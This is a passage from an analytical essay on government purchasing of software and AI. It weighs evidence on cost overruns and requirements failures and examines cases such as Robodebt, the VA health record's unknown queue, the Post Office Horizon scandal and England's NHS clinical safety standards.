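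Even if the department had signed, outsiders could not easily have confirmed that it was complying. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, and one of the policy's two forbidden uses, "mass surveillance", needs a precise definition before anyone can say whether it has occurred. A supplier can also abandon its limits when it wants a contract. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and it had no duty to consult the public about which ones to keep.

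Replacing the supplier's limits with "all lawful uses" makes the law the only limit in the contract. That would be enough if the law covered the harms in question, but the University of Oxford's comment describes significant gaps in the law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and argues that purchasing rules cannot fill them. A contract with this term can therefore be under-specified even though both parties have read it in full. The department may have internal rules or tests that prevent the same harms, but the supplier cannot enforce them.

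OpenAI's agreement shows that a supplier's product can restrict uses that the contract allows. The agreement permits any lawful use under existing legal authorities, but Tillipman observes that OpenAI runs the model only in its own cloud and controls its safety systems, which may restrict the department more in practice than Anthropic's terms would have. If so, the department got the wording it wanted but not the control. The public may also find it harder to learn about a restriction inside a supplier's safety system than one written into a contract.

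The larger effect may be on the terms other suppliers are willing to put in their contracts. The department could have ended Anthropic's contract or invited new bids, as in an ordinary failure to agree. Instead, it chose a penalty that threatened the rest of the company's business. Judge Henderson warned that any replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has increased uncertainty for contractors. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that the department buys so much technology that its terms can become de facto rules for the industry. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a standard clause that GSA soon drafted for civilian purchases. It would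 have stopped AI systems from refusing lawful government work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

Safety limits set by suppliers are therefore a weak substitute for government requirements. But this was one extraordinary dispute, involving weapons, a president and a company with unusually firm views. It shows how far a powerful buyer can go, but most agencies may treat the usage policies they accept differently.

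### Standard software caused trouble too

Sceptics can reply that little of this is new. Governments have bought standard software for decades, under licences they could not rewrite and with updates they did not choose. Spreadsheets are also general-purpose tools, and officials have used them for many tasks that no contract mentioned. Standard products can overrun their budgets as well. Phoenix was adapted from PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product, and the Canadian government still had to understand its own 80,000 pay rules.

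The argument that buying AI is a different kind of transaction has a weakness. Zave and Jackson's formula applies no matter who wrote the specification, so a benefits office still has to find out how employers report fortnightly pay, even though buying a finished model removes the stage at which a supplier would have asked about such things.

AI does differ from older standard software in ways that make those answers harder to use. The maker of a payroll package can list the rules the software applies, and a careful buyer can compare them with its own rules. Nobody can produce such a list for a language model. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer therefore has to rely much more on tests and repeat them when the model changes.

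Older packages also usually needed a long project to fit them to one purpose, whereas staff can use a language model for many purposes on its first day. Cost overruns in commissioned systems are little help in judging the risk of such immediate use. Standard products that agencies put into service without checking them against agency rules are more useful precedents.

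## How far requirements explain the record

The prediction about AI depends on the claim that poor requirements caused a substantial share of past software failures. Audits of Universal Credit, HealthCare.gov and Phoenix support this claim, but three troubled programmes are not enough to establish it. Larger datasets show how often software projects overrun and by how much, but include almost nothing about the causes. The evidence on causes comes from surveys and a few detailed investigations.

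### How often public projects overrun

In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) found that the typical public software project had no cost overrun but took 24 per cent longer than planned. They analysed 1,355 projects, which on average cost about $130 million and lasted 35 months. They gathered records from freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, from GAO and its foreign counterparts, and from public bodies' own documents.

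Eighteen per cent of the projects were cost outliers, with overruns above 25 per cent. The typical outlier ran 130 per cent over budget and 41 per cent over schedule. If overruns followed the bell curve used in most risk models, fewer than 1 per cent of projects would be outliers.

A project can also stay within its budget without succeeding. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that half of public IT projects in the previous four years had their budgets cut, by an average of 75 per cent. A project that loses most of its budget may cost less than planned because it delivers very little.

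Standard software carried more risk than bespoke, or custom, software. Cost outliers made up 24 per cent of standard software projects according to the paper's abstract, or 26 per cent according to one of its tables, compared with 18 per cent of bespoke projects. Phoenix, an adapted commercial product, fits this pattern. The dataset has no information on requirements, so it cannot show whether neglecting them explains the difference.

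An official planning a large AI system could use 18 per cent as a first estimate of the chance of a serious overrun. That figure would be a poor guide for a city's chatbot subscription or an agency's one-dollar licence, which cost far less and involve little development work.

### Extreme overruns

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger set of 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies and the rest from companies. It probably overlaps with the earlier dataset, since both use US federal records. The dataset leaves out cancelled projects, so it misses some of the worst failures.

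The researchers had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate because a few overruns were enormous. The worst was on a job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

The large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted curve implies that the share costing more than x times the estimate is:

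(x / 2)^(−1.3)

About 41 per cent of these projects therefore cost more than four times the estimate, and 5 per cent cost more than 20 times. The chance of the cost doubling again does not fall as the overrun grows. Of the projects that cost more than four times the estimate, 41 per cent also cost more than eight times.

A troubled project's final cost is hard to forecast. A manager whose project has already cost twice the estimate cannot assume that the worst is over. On the fitted curve, the median final cost of such projects is about 3.4 times the estimate, but the mean is nearly nine times. Averages from past projects are also unstable, because one new disaster can shift them a long way. A government can expect some of its projects to go disastrously over budget, but it cannot tell from the curve which ones.

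The article originally put 26.5 per cent of observations in this tail, so a reader could easily conclude that a quarter of all projects had cost more than twice their estimate. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explained in *Author's clarification* that this was a share of only the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Of those, 495 cost more than twice their estimate, which is about 11 per cent of all 4,677 projects.

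Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns come from dependencies between the parts of a system. If many components rely on one that goes wrong, the problem spreads. They tested this by simulating a project with 300 components. About half had no dependencies, but one was linked to 75 others and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, they gave one random component an overrun of random size and passed the same overrun along the chain of linked components. The resulting project costs were consistent with a power law.

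The simulation shows that dependencies could produce the pattern, but not that they did. The researchers chose to include the two highly connected components, and they let a single component overrun by up to 280 times its planned cost, the largest ratio in their real data. The simulated power law also began at about 29 times the estimated cost, while the real one began at twice the estimate.

If the explanation is right, the size of a failure is a poor guide to the size of the original mistake. A requirement discovered late could cause a series of other problems, but so could a faulty component. The same omission might delay one project by a week and another by several years, depending on how many other parts it affected. An auditor who saw only the second project might overestimate how much requirements matter.

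### Public and private projects

Comparing governments with companies gives only mixed support to the view that government institutions are to blame for failed software projects. In the 2022 dataset, public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times, but the medians were close, at 1.0 and 0.9. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the power-law patterns of US government and company projects.

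The averages are also hard to compare. Public projects were larger, with a median estimate of $1.7 million, against $0.4 million for private ones. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to share their records. The researchers suspect that these firms perform better than the rest, which would make the private sector look better than it is.

The consultancy McKinsey reports a wider gap. In *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, it says that eight in ten public projects take longer than expected, compared with just over half of private ones. Its *Mitigating risk in IT megaprojects* cites joint research with Oxford University, which found that public projects were six times as likely as comparable private ones to overrun on cost. McKinsey attributes this to how long public projects last. Budzier and Flyvbjerg, whose research McKinsey supported, also found that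 each additional year raised the average cost risk by 4.2 percentage points. In the larger 2022 dataset, however, overruns did not differ significantly between short, medium and long projects.

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Oslo, Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that projects with a public client were likely to overrun their planned effort by more than comparable private projects.

Public projects probably run late more often than private ones, but the evidence that they go over budget more often is weaker. IT may be unusually risky whoever buys it. In 2025, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and others compared 11,011 projects of 23 types, from roads to nuclear power. Percival concludes from their work, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, that IT is a special class of risk. None of these comparisons shows whether governments specify their requirements worse than companies do.

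### What people in the industry blame

The best-known evidence that requirements cause failure is a 1994 survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, republished in its *Chaos Report* (2014). The 365 IT executives surveyed worked in companies and government, and only 16 per cent of their projects had finished on time, on budget and with every planned feature.

| Reason the executives gave | Share of responses for cancelled projects | Share of responses for late, over-budget or incomplete projects |
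|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requirements | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| Lack of user involvement or input | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Changing requirements | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Everything else | 65.8% | 63.1% |

Incomplete requirements were the most cited reason for cancellation. But even if a lack of user involvement is counted as a requirements problem, nearly two-thirds of the responses were about other problems, such as a lack of resources, unrealistic expectations or weak support from senior managers.

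In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found serious problems with the survey's most famous result, an average cost overrun of 189 per cent. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 had found overruns of 33 or 34 per cent. The Standish Group sometimes described its figure as an overrun of 189 per cent and sometimes as a total cost of 189 per cent of the estimate, which would be an overrun of 89 per cent. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had selected the projects, the company replied that answering would be like giving its business away.

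Standish wrote in a later report that it had asked executives to "share failure stories", which would help explain why so many of the projects had gone badly. This request also weakens the ranking of causes, because the executives may have described their most memorable failures instead of their usual projects.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied the Standish definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect how those projects had gone. The definitions compare a project with its first estimates, so a manager can make a mediocre project count as a success by padding the budget. Eveleens and Verhoef warn that using the definitions as targets corrupts good estimating practice.

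Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, accepts that the exact percentages are unreliable but argues that later studies support the broader finding about requirements. One such study is NaPiRE, a survey of 228 companies by Méndez Fernández and colleagues. Each respondent chose the five most serious problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements appeared in 48 per cent of the answers, and under-specified, overly abstract requirements appeared in 33 per cent.

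Respondents did not always think that these problems had caused a project to fail. Of the 109 who chose incomplete or hidden requirements, 43 named them as a major cause of failure, and 28 of the 76 who chose under-specified requirements said the same of those. The share was higher for changing goals and requirements (39 of 76) and for insufficient support from the customer (24 of 45).

NaPiRE is good evidence that requirements problems are common, but it cannot show how they compare with other causes of failure. All 21 options were requirements problems, so respondents could not choose bad code or an incompetent supplier. Respondents represented companies, and only a minority worked in the public sector.

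Engineers also disagree about how much a late correction costs. Burkin cites a well-known estimate that a problem found after delivery is often about 100 times as expensive to fix as one found during requirements and design, or about five times for small, non-critical systems. But a later analysis of 171 projects found that, in most cases, issues did not take significantly longer to fix later. All of those projects used the same disciplined development process, so the result may not apply to a chaotic government programme.

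### Five Danish investigations

Søren Lauesen, a Danish computer scientist, investigated failed projects much as investigators study air accidents. *IT Project Failures, Causes and Cures* (Lauesen, 2020) covers five large government programmes: a land registry, a national travel card, a police case system, a debt collection system and a hospital records system. He worked with Denmark's national auditors on four of them. An investigation took about nine months and included suppliers and outside users as well as the government buyer.

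This method can uncover things that a questionnaire would miss. For example, people often told Lauesen that they had carried out a usability test when they had only discussed the screens with a few users. He identified 37 root causes, of which about 15 affected each project. Only one related to programming: connecting the new system to existing ones was harder than expected.

The Land Registry shows that a long requirements document can omit the most important information. In 2009 it replaced paper records of property ownership and mortgages with an online system. *Damages and damage causes in large government IT projects* (Lauesen, 2022) reports that the requirements ran to 406 pages but did not explain who would use the system, when or for what. They included detailed descriptions of screens that were "for inspiration only". In the finished system, recording the ownership of a house took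 22 screens.

Lauesen does not report how many of his 37 causes concern requirements, but his descriptions make a rough count possible.

| Relation to requirements | Causes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or vague | Officials did not identify users' needs; the requirements did not cover those needs; the rules were too complex for the buyer to specify; ambiguous wording led the supplier to accept an expensive interpretation | 4 |
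| Excessive or too prescriptive | The buyer described the solution in detail; the buyer made heavy demands and assumed that they were free | 2 |
| Closely related | Nobody planned the new work processes; the buyer insisted on its own solution; planners misjudged how fast staff could work; managers had no business goals or forgot them | 4 |
| Other | Testing, training, cost estimates, staffing, risk management and other matters | 27 |

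On the narrowest count, four of the 37 causes involve under-specification. Adding excessive requirements brings the count to six, and adding closely related causes brings it to ten. Lauesen estimates that writing requirements around users' problems, a method he developed and has reason to favour, would prevent or reduce nine of the causes. Even on that estimate, about three-quarters would be unaffected.

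Requirements do not necessarily account for a quarter of the damage, because the proportions depend on how finely an investigator divides the causes, and Lauesen has 13 separate categories for management alone. Poor requirements were also more widespread than many other causes. They were present in all five projects and caused damage in four. In the fifth, the hospital records system, 15 other causes did damage but poor requirements did not, because the buyer chose a widely used product that could already do what hospitals needed, including things the buyer had forgotten to ask for.

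One episode at the Land Registry suggests that better elicitation can help. The project also had to register car loans, but managers postponed this part. When they returned to it, the work was painless. They told Lauesen that they had learned to start by finding out what users needed. However, the car-loan system was much simpler, so better elicitation may not be the only reason the work went well.

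Developers from private companies told Lauesen that they saw the same causes in their own work. They thought industry had an advantage because companies replan a project when serious problems appear and can close one without shame. If they are right, governments may differ from companies more in how they react when a project is going wrong than in how they write requirements.

### The missing comparison group

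Lauesen studied projects that had attracted national attention because of their problems, so he can't show how often the same causes occur in successful ones. Most audits have this limitation. If successful projects have incomplete requirements almost as often as failed ones, incomplete requirements are a poor predictor of failure.

**An invented example.** Suppose that 18 per cent of projects become cost outliers, as in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's sample. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the outliers had incomplete requirements, but so did 60 per cent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, the numbers would be:

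| | Incomplete requirements | Complete requirements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost outliers | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Other projects | 492 | 328 | 820 |
| Total | 636 | 364 | 1,000 |

An official who found incomplete requirements in a new project should raise its estimated risk of becoming an outlier only from 18 per cent to about 23 per cent, because 144 of the 636 projects with that fault became outliers. Finding complete requirements would be more informative, since it would lower the estimate to about 10 per cent. An auditor who examined only the outliers might well call incomplete requirements the main cause, because four out of five outliers had them.

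How strongly incomplete requirements predict failure depends heavily on how common they are among successful projects. If only 20 per cent of successful projects had them, finding them in a project would raise its risk of failure to about 47 per cent. Neither the Danish investigations nor the large cost datasets supply the actual percentage.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. Investigators who know a project failed will look for mistakes, and almost any large project has a requirement that somebody forgot or changed. Staff on Perform, Norway's successful pension programme, added to their requirements throughout the work. If Perform had failed, an auditor could have blamed those additions. Similarly, the Standish Group's own report presents a technology project at Banco Itamarati, a Brazilian bank, as a success, but the report's scorecard shows the project lacked a clear statement of requirements.

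Some research compares successful projects with failed ones. Méndez Fernández and colleagues cite a survey in Australia and the United States which found that the best predictors of success were good requirements, user involvement and effective requirements management. This is evidence that requirements matter, but people who know how a project ended may remember its requirements as better or worse than they were.

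Even if failed projects reliably had worse requirements than successful ones, that would not prove that the requirements caused the failures. A rushed deadline can lead officials to skip elicitation and also leave too little time for testing, so the project would have both incomplete requirements and a large overrun. To separate these effects, researchers would need to rate the requirements of many projects before anyone knew the results, then compare projects with similar sizes and deadlines.

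### From overruns to public harm

The figures justify planning for a serious cost overrun in about one in six large public software projects. The surveys and investigations also give officials good reason to check requirements early, because gaps are common and have damaged several important programmes. But this evidence does not show that requirements are the main cause of failure, or support a confident prediction that an AI purchase with incomplete requirements will fail.

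They are an even weaker guide to whether a system will hurt people. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out how well systems met their users' needs, because judging that is subjective.

The Land Registry's software and internal costs rose from 266 million to 318 million kroner, an overrun of about 20 per cent, which would not count as a cost outlier. But for seven months after the system's launch, about 30 per cent of registrations took 50 days instead of the permitted ten. Citizens lost money because they could not get loans when they had planned to. The system later became a success for the registry and the financial sector, although ordinary people still found it hard to use.

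The hospital records system launched on time and on budget, under heavy pressure from managers and the supplier. Doctors then needed longer for each patient, and waiting lists grew. Only two of the five programmes Lauesen studied had large cost overruns, but all five fell short of the results the government wanted.

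## Whether safety and accountability requirements fare worse than others

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' electronic health record and the British Post Office's Horizon system all went into service and harmed people who had no part in designing or buying them. They are closer precedents for harmful AI than projects that only cost too much. In each case, the requirement that would have prevented the harm could have been missing, vague, or known and ignored. Better requirements gathering can supply a missing requirement or clarify a vague one, but it cannot help when officials ignore a requirement they already know about.

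### Robodebt

Australian law sets each fortnight's benefit according to what the claimant earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS) searched for past overpayments using average income instead. It took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. If the average was more than the claimant could earn without losing benefit, DHS assumed it had overpaid her and demanded the money back unless she could show otherwise.

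Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings for them. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of employment, averaging would assign A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, and DHS would send her a debt notice. As with the monthly limit that cut off the cleaner, the arithmetic would be correct but based on a false assumption, in this case that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

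DHS had long used averaging, but sparingly. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's findings, describes how compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked employers for details of individual payments. These checks limited the damage from an unreliable calculation, much as Canada's pay advisers coped with late paperwork before Phoenix. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three tax years alone, and DHS wanted as few staff involved as possible.

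Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

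The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior DHS manager intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that a deputy secretary of DSS intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation of the scheme. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people, including Morrison. The requirement that the scheme be lawful was known but ignored. Parliament had written it into an Act, and the government's own lawyers had explained it.

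The requirement for a fair way to contest a debt has a different history. In 2014 DHS's lawyers worried that the debts would be inaccurate, and suggested telling people about a possible debt without quoting a figure. The director developing the idea wrote to colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". One of his staff later told the Royal Commission of a consensus that internal reviews and appeals already dealt with the risk.

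That view assumed that people with a wrong debt would notice the mistake and be able to prove it, and DHS then made both harder. It left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. Its debt notices did not explain the calculation. People needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. DHS consulted no outside welfare groups and did not test the response screens on users before it began sending 20,000 notices a week.

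Only about 40 per cent of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact, so DHS could have foreseen that it would average most people's income. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

Members of the appeals tribunal set aside some debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants were unlikely to hear about them.

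Robodebt would have met a requirement that claimants have a right of appeal. A usable requirement would have specified that DHS must let claimants see the figures behind a debt, establish the debt before collecting it, and check similar cases after a successful appeal. DHS set no accountability requirement like this for the design.

The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt without other evidence. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Members of a class action received about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The case was reopened after the Royal Commission produced new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000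 people will receive this money. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), lists among the issues both a failure to find out that the scheme was unlawful and "knowledge of or reckless indifference to such unlawfulness".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would explicitly require safeguards that Robodebt lacked. The Commission recommended that budget proposals should state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of the process, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules.

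These recommendations cover simple arithmetic as well as machine-learning models. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, so a safeguard written only for AI would not have covered it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

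### The veterans' "unknown queue"

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began using a new electronic health record at the Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, the first site in a modernisation programme costing more than $21 billion, according to Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022). Doctors used the record to order tests, scans and appointments. If an order's routing information was incomplete, the software put the order in a holding area called the "unknown queue" without warning the doctor. The clinic or laboratory that should have acted never saw the order. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans* reports that the record failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders.

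In *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue*, the department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), traced multiple cases of patient harm to the queue. It found that the supplier, Oracle Cerner, had not told users that the queue existed and had left the department to deal with the consequences.

Clinical reviewers followed up the lost orders and found 149 cases of harm, of which they classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor, according to TechTarget's *OIG Report Finds Oracle Cerner VA EHR Has Put Patient Safety at Risk*. One of the major cases involved a homeless veteran at risk of suicide. *Roughly 150 Patients Harmed by Flaw* (2022) reports that a psychiatrist saw him in December 2020, prescribed medication and ordered a follow-up appointment, but the order went into the queue and nobody scheduled the visit.

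The queue sensibly kept orders that the software could not deliver, so a test of that function could have passed. But the requirement was that every order reach someone who could act on it, or that the doctor learn that it had not. Keeping undelivered orders meets this requirement only if somebody checks the queue, and staff did not know it existed.

MeriTalk quotes the inspector general's finding that every version of Oracle Cerner's product has an option to activate the queue, so it was not built specially for veterans. A buyer of standard software therefore has to ask what the product does with work it cannot process, as well as what it does when everything works.

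The requirement was missing from the working system. The inspector general's finding about what users were told does not show whether the contract had a term on undelivered orders, because a supplier can fail to mention a feature whether or not its contract covers that feature.

From 2021, however, the department knew about the danger. A patient safety team visited Spokane in May and identified 60 safety concerns, with the queue ranked among the three most dangerous. In November the deputy secretary received information about harm to patients, according to testimony by VA OIG (2022). By December the department's health administration had rated the risk as major, frequent and very difficult to detect. The testimony also counts 1,134 patient safety events of all kinds up to May 2022. VA OIG told the Senate that in June 2022 hundreds of orders were still in the queue across the sites using the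 record.

Meanwhile, according to testimony by VA OIG (2024), leaders who knew in 2021 of users' continuing difficulties chose to install the record at four more medical centres. The testimony mainly concerned how the record handled medicines. For example, changes to a patient's list of current drugs did not routinely appear at the next appointment. Like the queue, this case shows that identifying a danger did not give anyone the power or the will to stop the next installation.

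### Horizon and the reliability of computer evidence

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system for its branches, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of those branches and had to cover any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Prosecutors relied on its records, and hundreds of subpostmasters were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of them itself. The barrister Duncan Atkinson examines this practice in his *Report to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*.

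English law once required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to provide evidence that the computer had been working properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Computer Weekly quotes a submission that called this "far too strict" and proposed that courts presume the computer was working properly, leaving the defence to argue otherwise. The submission gave the example of Post Office theft cases, in which the accused subpostmaster was often the only person who could provide the required evidence.

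Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that computers work unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster accused based on Horizon's figures then had to find a fault in a system whose internal records she could not see. Robodebt put a similar burden on claimants, who had to disprove a debt without knowing how DHS had calculated it.

People advising the Post Office noticed a weakness in Horizon's records. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Transcript (13/06/2024)* (2024), counsel reads out an email from around the summer of 2013. Horizon had automatically reversed a transaction after a system failure, but its logs made it look as if the subpostmaster had entered the reversal by hand. The writer saw a "remote possibility" that this would cause problems when the data was used in prosecutions.

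Logs like these could lead an investigator to blame a person for something the computer had done. A subpostmaster on trial might have seen this as her defence, but the email describes it as a possible problem for the evidence.

The law had contained the reliability requirement, but Parliament removed it as Horizon was arriving. Neither the repeal nor the email shows whether the Post Office's contract with its supplier also set a standard for records used in court. If it did, the Post Office and its supplier ignored that standard. If it did not, the Post Office under-specified a system it was going to base criminal charges on.

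### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. US forces were using Maven, which had begun without documented requirements, to help select targets, but no published evidence establishes that AI caused this strike.

The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline goes further than the findings, which name AI as one of several factors. "Overreliance" also describes how people used the software,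 and old intelligence can mislead an analyst who has no AI.

Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

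The Pentagon opened its investigation of the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

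The public therefore does not know what Maven displayed about the building, who checked it against a recent image, or who approved the target. The Pentagon may have complete records, which would let its own investigators reconstruct the decision. Even if a contract requires a system to keep such records, it cannot make a government publish them.

### How often specification is to blame when systems hurt people

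*Out of control* (2003), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is one of the few analyses that sort dangerous failures by cause. It examines accidents and near misses involving industrial control systems, the equipment that starts, stops and regulates machinery. FMLink's article *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results for 34 incidents, each assigned one primary cause. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

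| Primary cause | Share | Approximate number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specification was the largest cause by a wide margin. In the Standish Group's survey, by contrast, incomplete requirements accounted for 13 per cent of the reasons executives gave for cancelled projects. This difference might seem to suggest that poor specification matters more when a system injures people than when it wastes money.

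The two figures do not support that comparison very well. HSE's analysts chose one primary cause for each incident, while Standish's executives spread their answers across many reasons. The HSE study's "specification" category also covers more than forgotten requirements. With only 34 incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent, even if HSE had drawn them at random.

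HSE wrote the booklet to teach engineers about preventable mistakes, so it had reason to prefer incidents with a clear lesson, and it did not select them at random. The study also lacks a comparison group, as do the audits of failed projects.

The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, but HSE maintained in 2003 that its findings still applied despite advances in technology. The second line of the table may be the most useful for AI. A fifth of the incidents came from changes made after the system was in service, and a supplier's update to a language model is such a change.

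### England's mandatory safety standards

If governments neglect safety because nobody writes the requirements down, a compulsory written standard should solve much of the problem. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two. DCB0129 applies to companies that make digital health tools, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other bodies that deploy them. Both have statutory force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to Healthcare in Europe. An NHS body must not buy a tool that lacks the maker's safety assurance or deploy one without completing its own, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Digital health technology compliance with clinical safety standards* (2025).

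Having two standards makes sense in Zave and Jackson's terms. A manufacturer can show how its software behaves, but only the hospital knows how its staff work and which other systems the software must exchange data with. These conditions vary, so a product that is safe in one hospital can be dangerous in another.

Both standards require a hazard log, which is a running list of the ways a tool could hurt a patient. For each hazard, the organisation records the cause, how severe and how likely the harm is, what it has done to reduce the risk, and the evidence that this works. The veterans' queue might have produced an entry like this invented one:

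| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A doctor's order reaches nobody |
| Cause | The routing information is incomplete |
| Possible harm | A patient at risk of suicide misses an appointment |
| Initial rating | Major severity, frequent |
| Controls | The software alerts the doctor, and a named team clears the queue every day |
| Evidence | Staff send test orders with missing routing information and confirm that each one triggers an alert |
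| Remaining risk | The alert goes to a doctor who is on leave |

Each organisation must also appoint a clinician as its clinical safety officer. The officer oversees this work and approves the safety case, the written argument that the tool is safe enough to use. Robodebt lacked an equivalent role, as nobody with authority had the job of protecting claimants from wrong debts. On paper, the NHS has both a testable requirement and a person to defend it.

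To find out whether NHS bodies follow the standards, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 organisations in early 2025. They asked how many digital tools each one used and how many had the required assurance. Of the 204 that replied, 178 supplied full or partial data, covering 14,747 deployments. More than 10,000 of these, about 70 per cent, had no documented safety assurance, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. BMJ Group reports that only 17 per cent were fully assured.

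The median organisation had fully assured about a quarter of its tools, but the share varied widely. A quarter of organisations had assured fewer than 8 per cent, and another quarter had assured more than 55 per cent. The share across all tools was lower than the median organisation's share, which suggests that organisations with many tools did worse. The average hospital trust or other provider reported 107 tools.

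Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. In a follow-up study published in 2026, the researchers investigated why compliance was low and examined how many safety officers organisations had. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports that they also called for a balance between central assessment and local checks. A central body could assess a widely used product once, so that each hospital's officer would only have to deal with local risks. The follow-up leaves out general practice and adult social care, where compliance remains unknown.

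The study measures whether organisations did what the law requires, not how many patients were harmed. A missing document does not prove that a tool is dangerous. A hospital may have tested a tool carefully but kept no record, and some organisations may have lost track of paperwork that a supplier had completed. Some of the 14,747 deployments probably carry little risk. Even a complete hazard log can list the wrong hazards.

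It is still the best evidence that under-specification is not the main danger. The English standards state who must do what before a tool reaches patients, but most deployments lacked the documents to show that anyone had done it. As far as the records show, the standards were widely ignored. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, called the findings "alarming" but not surprising.

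### Did other requirements do better?

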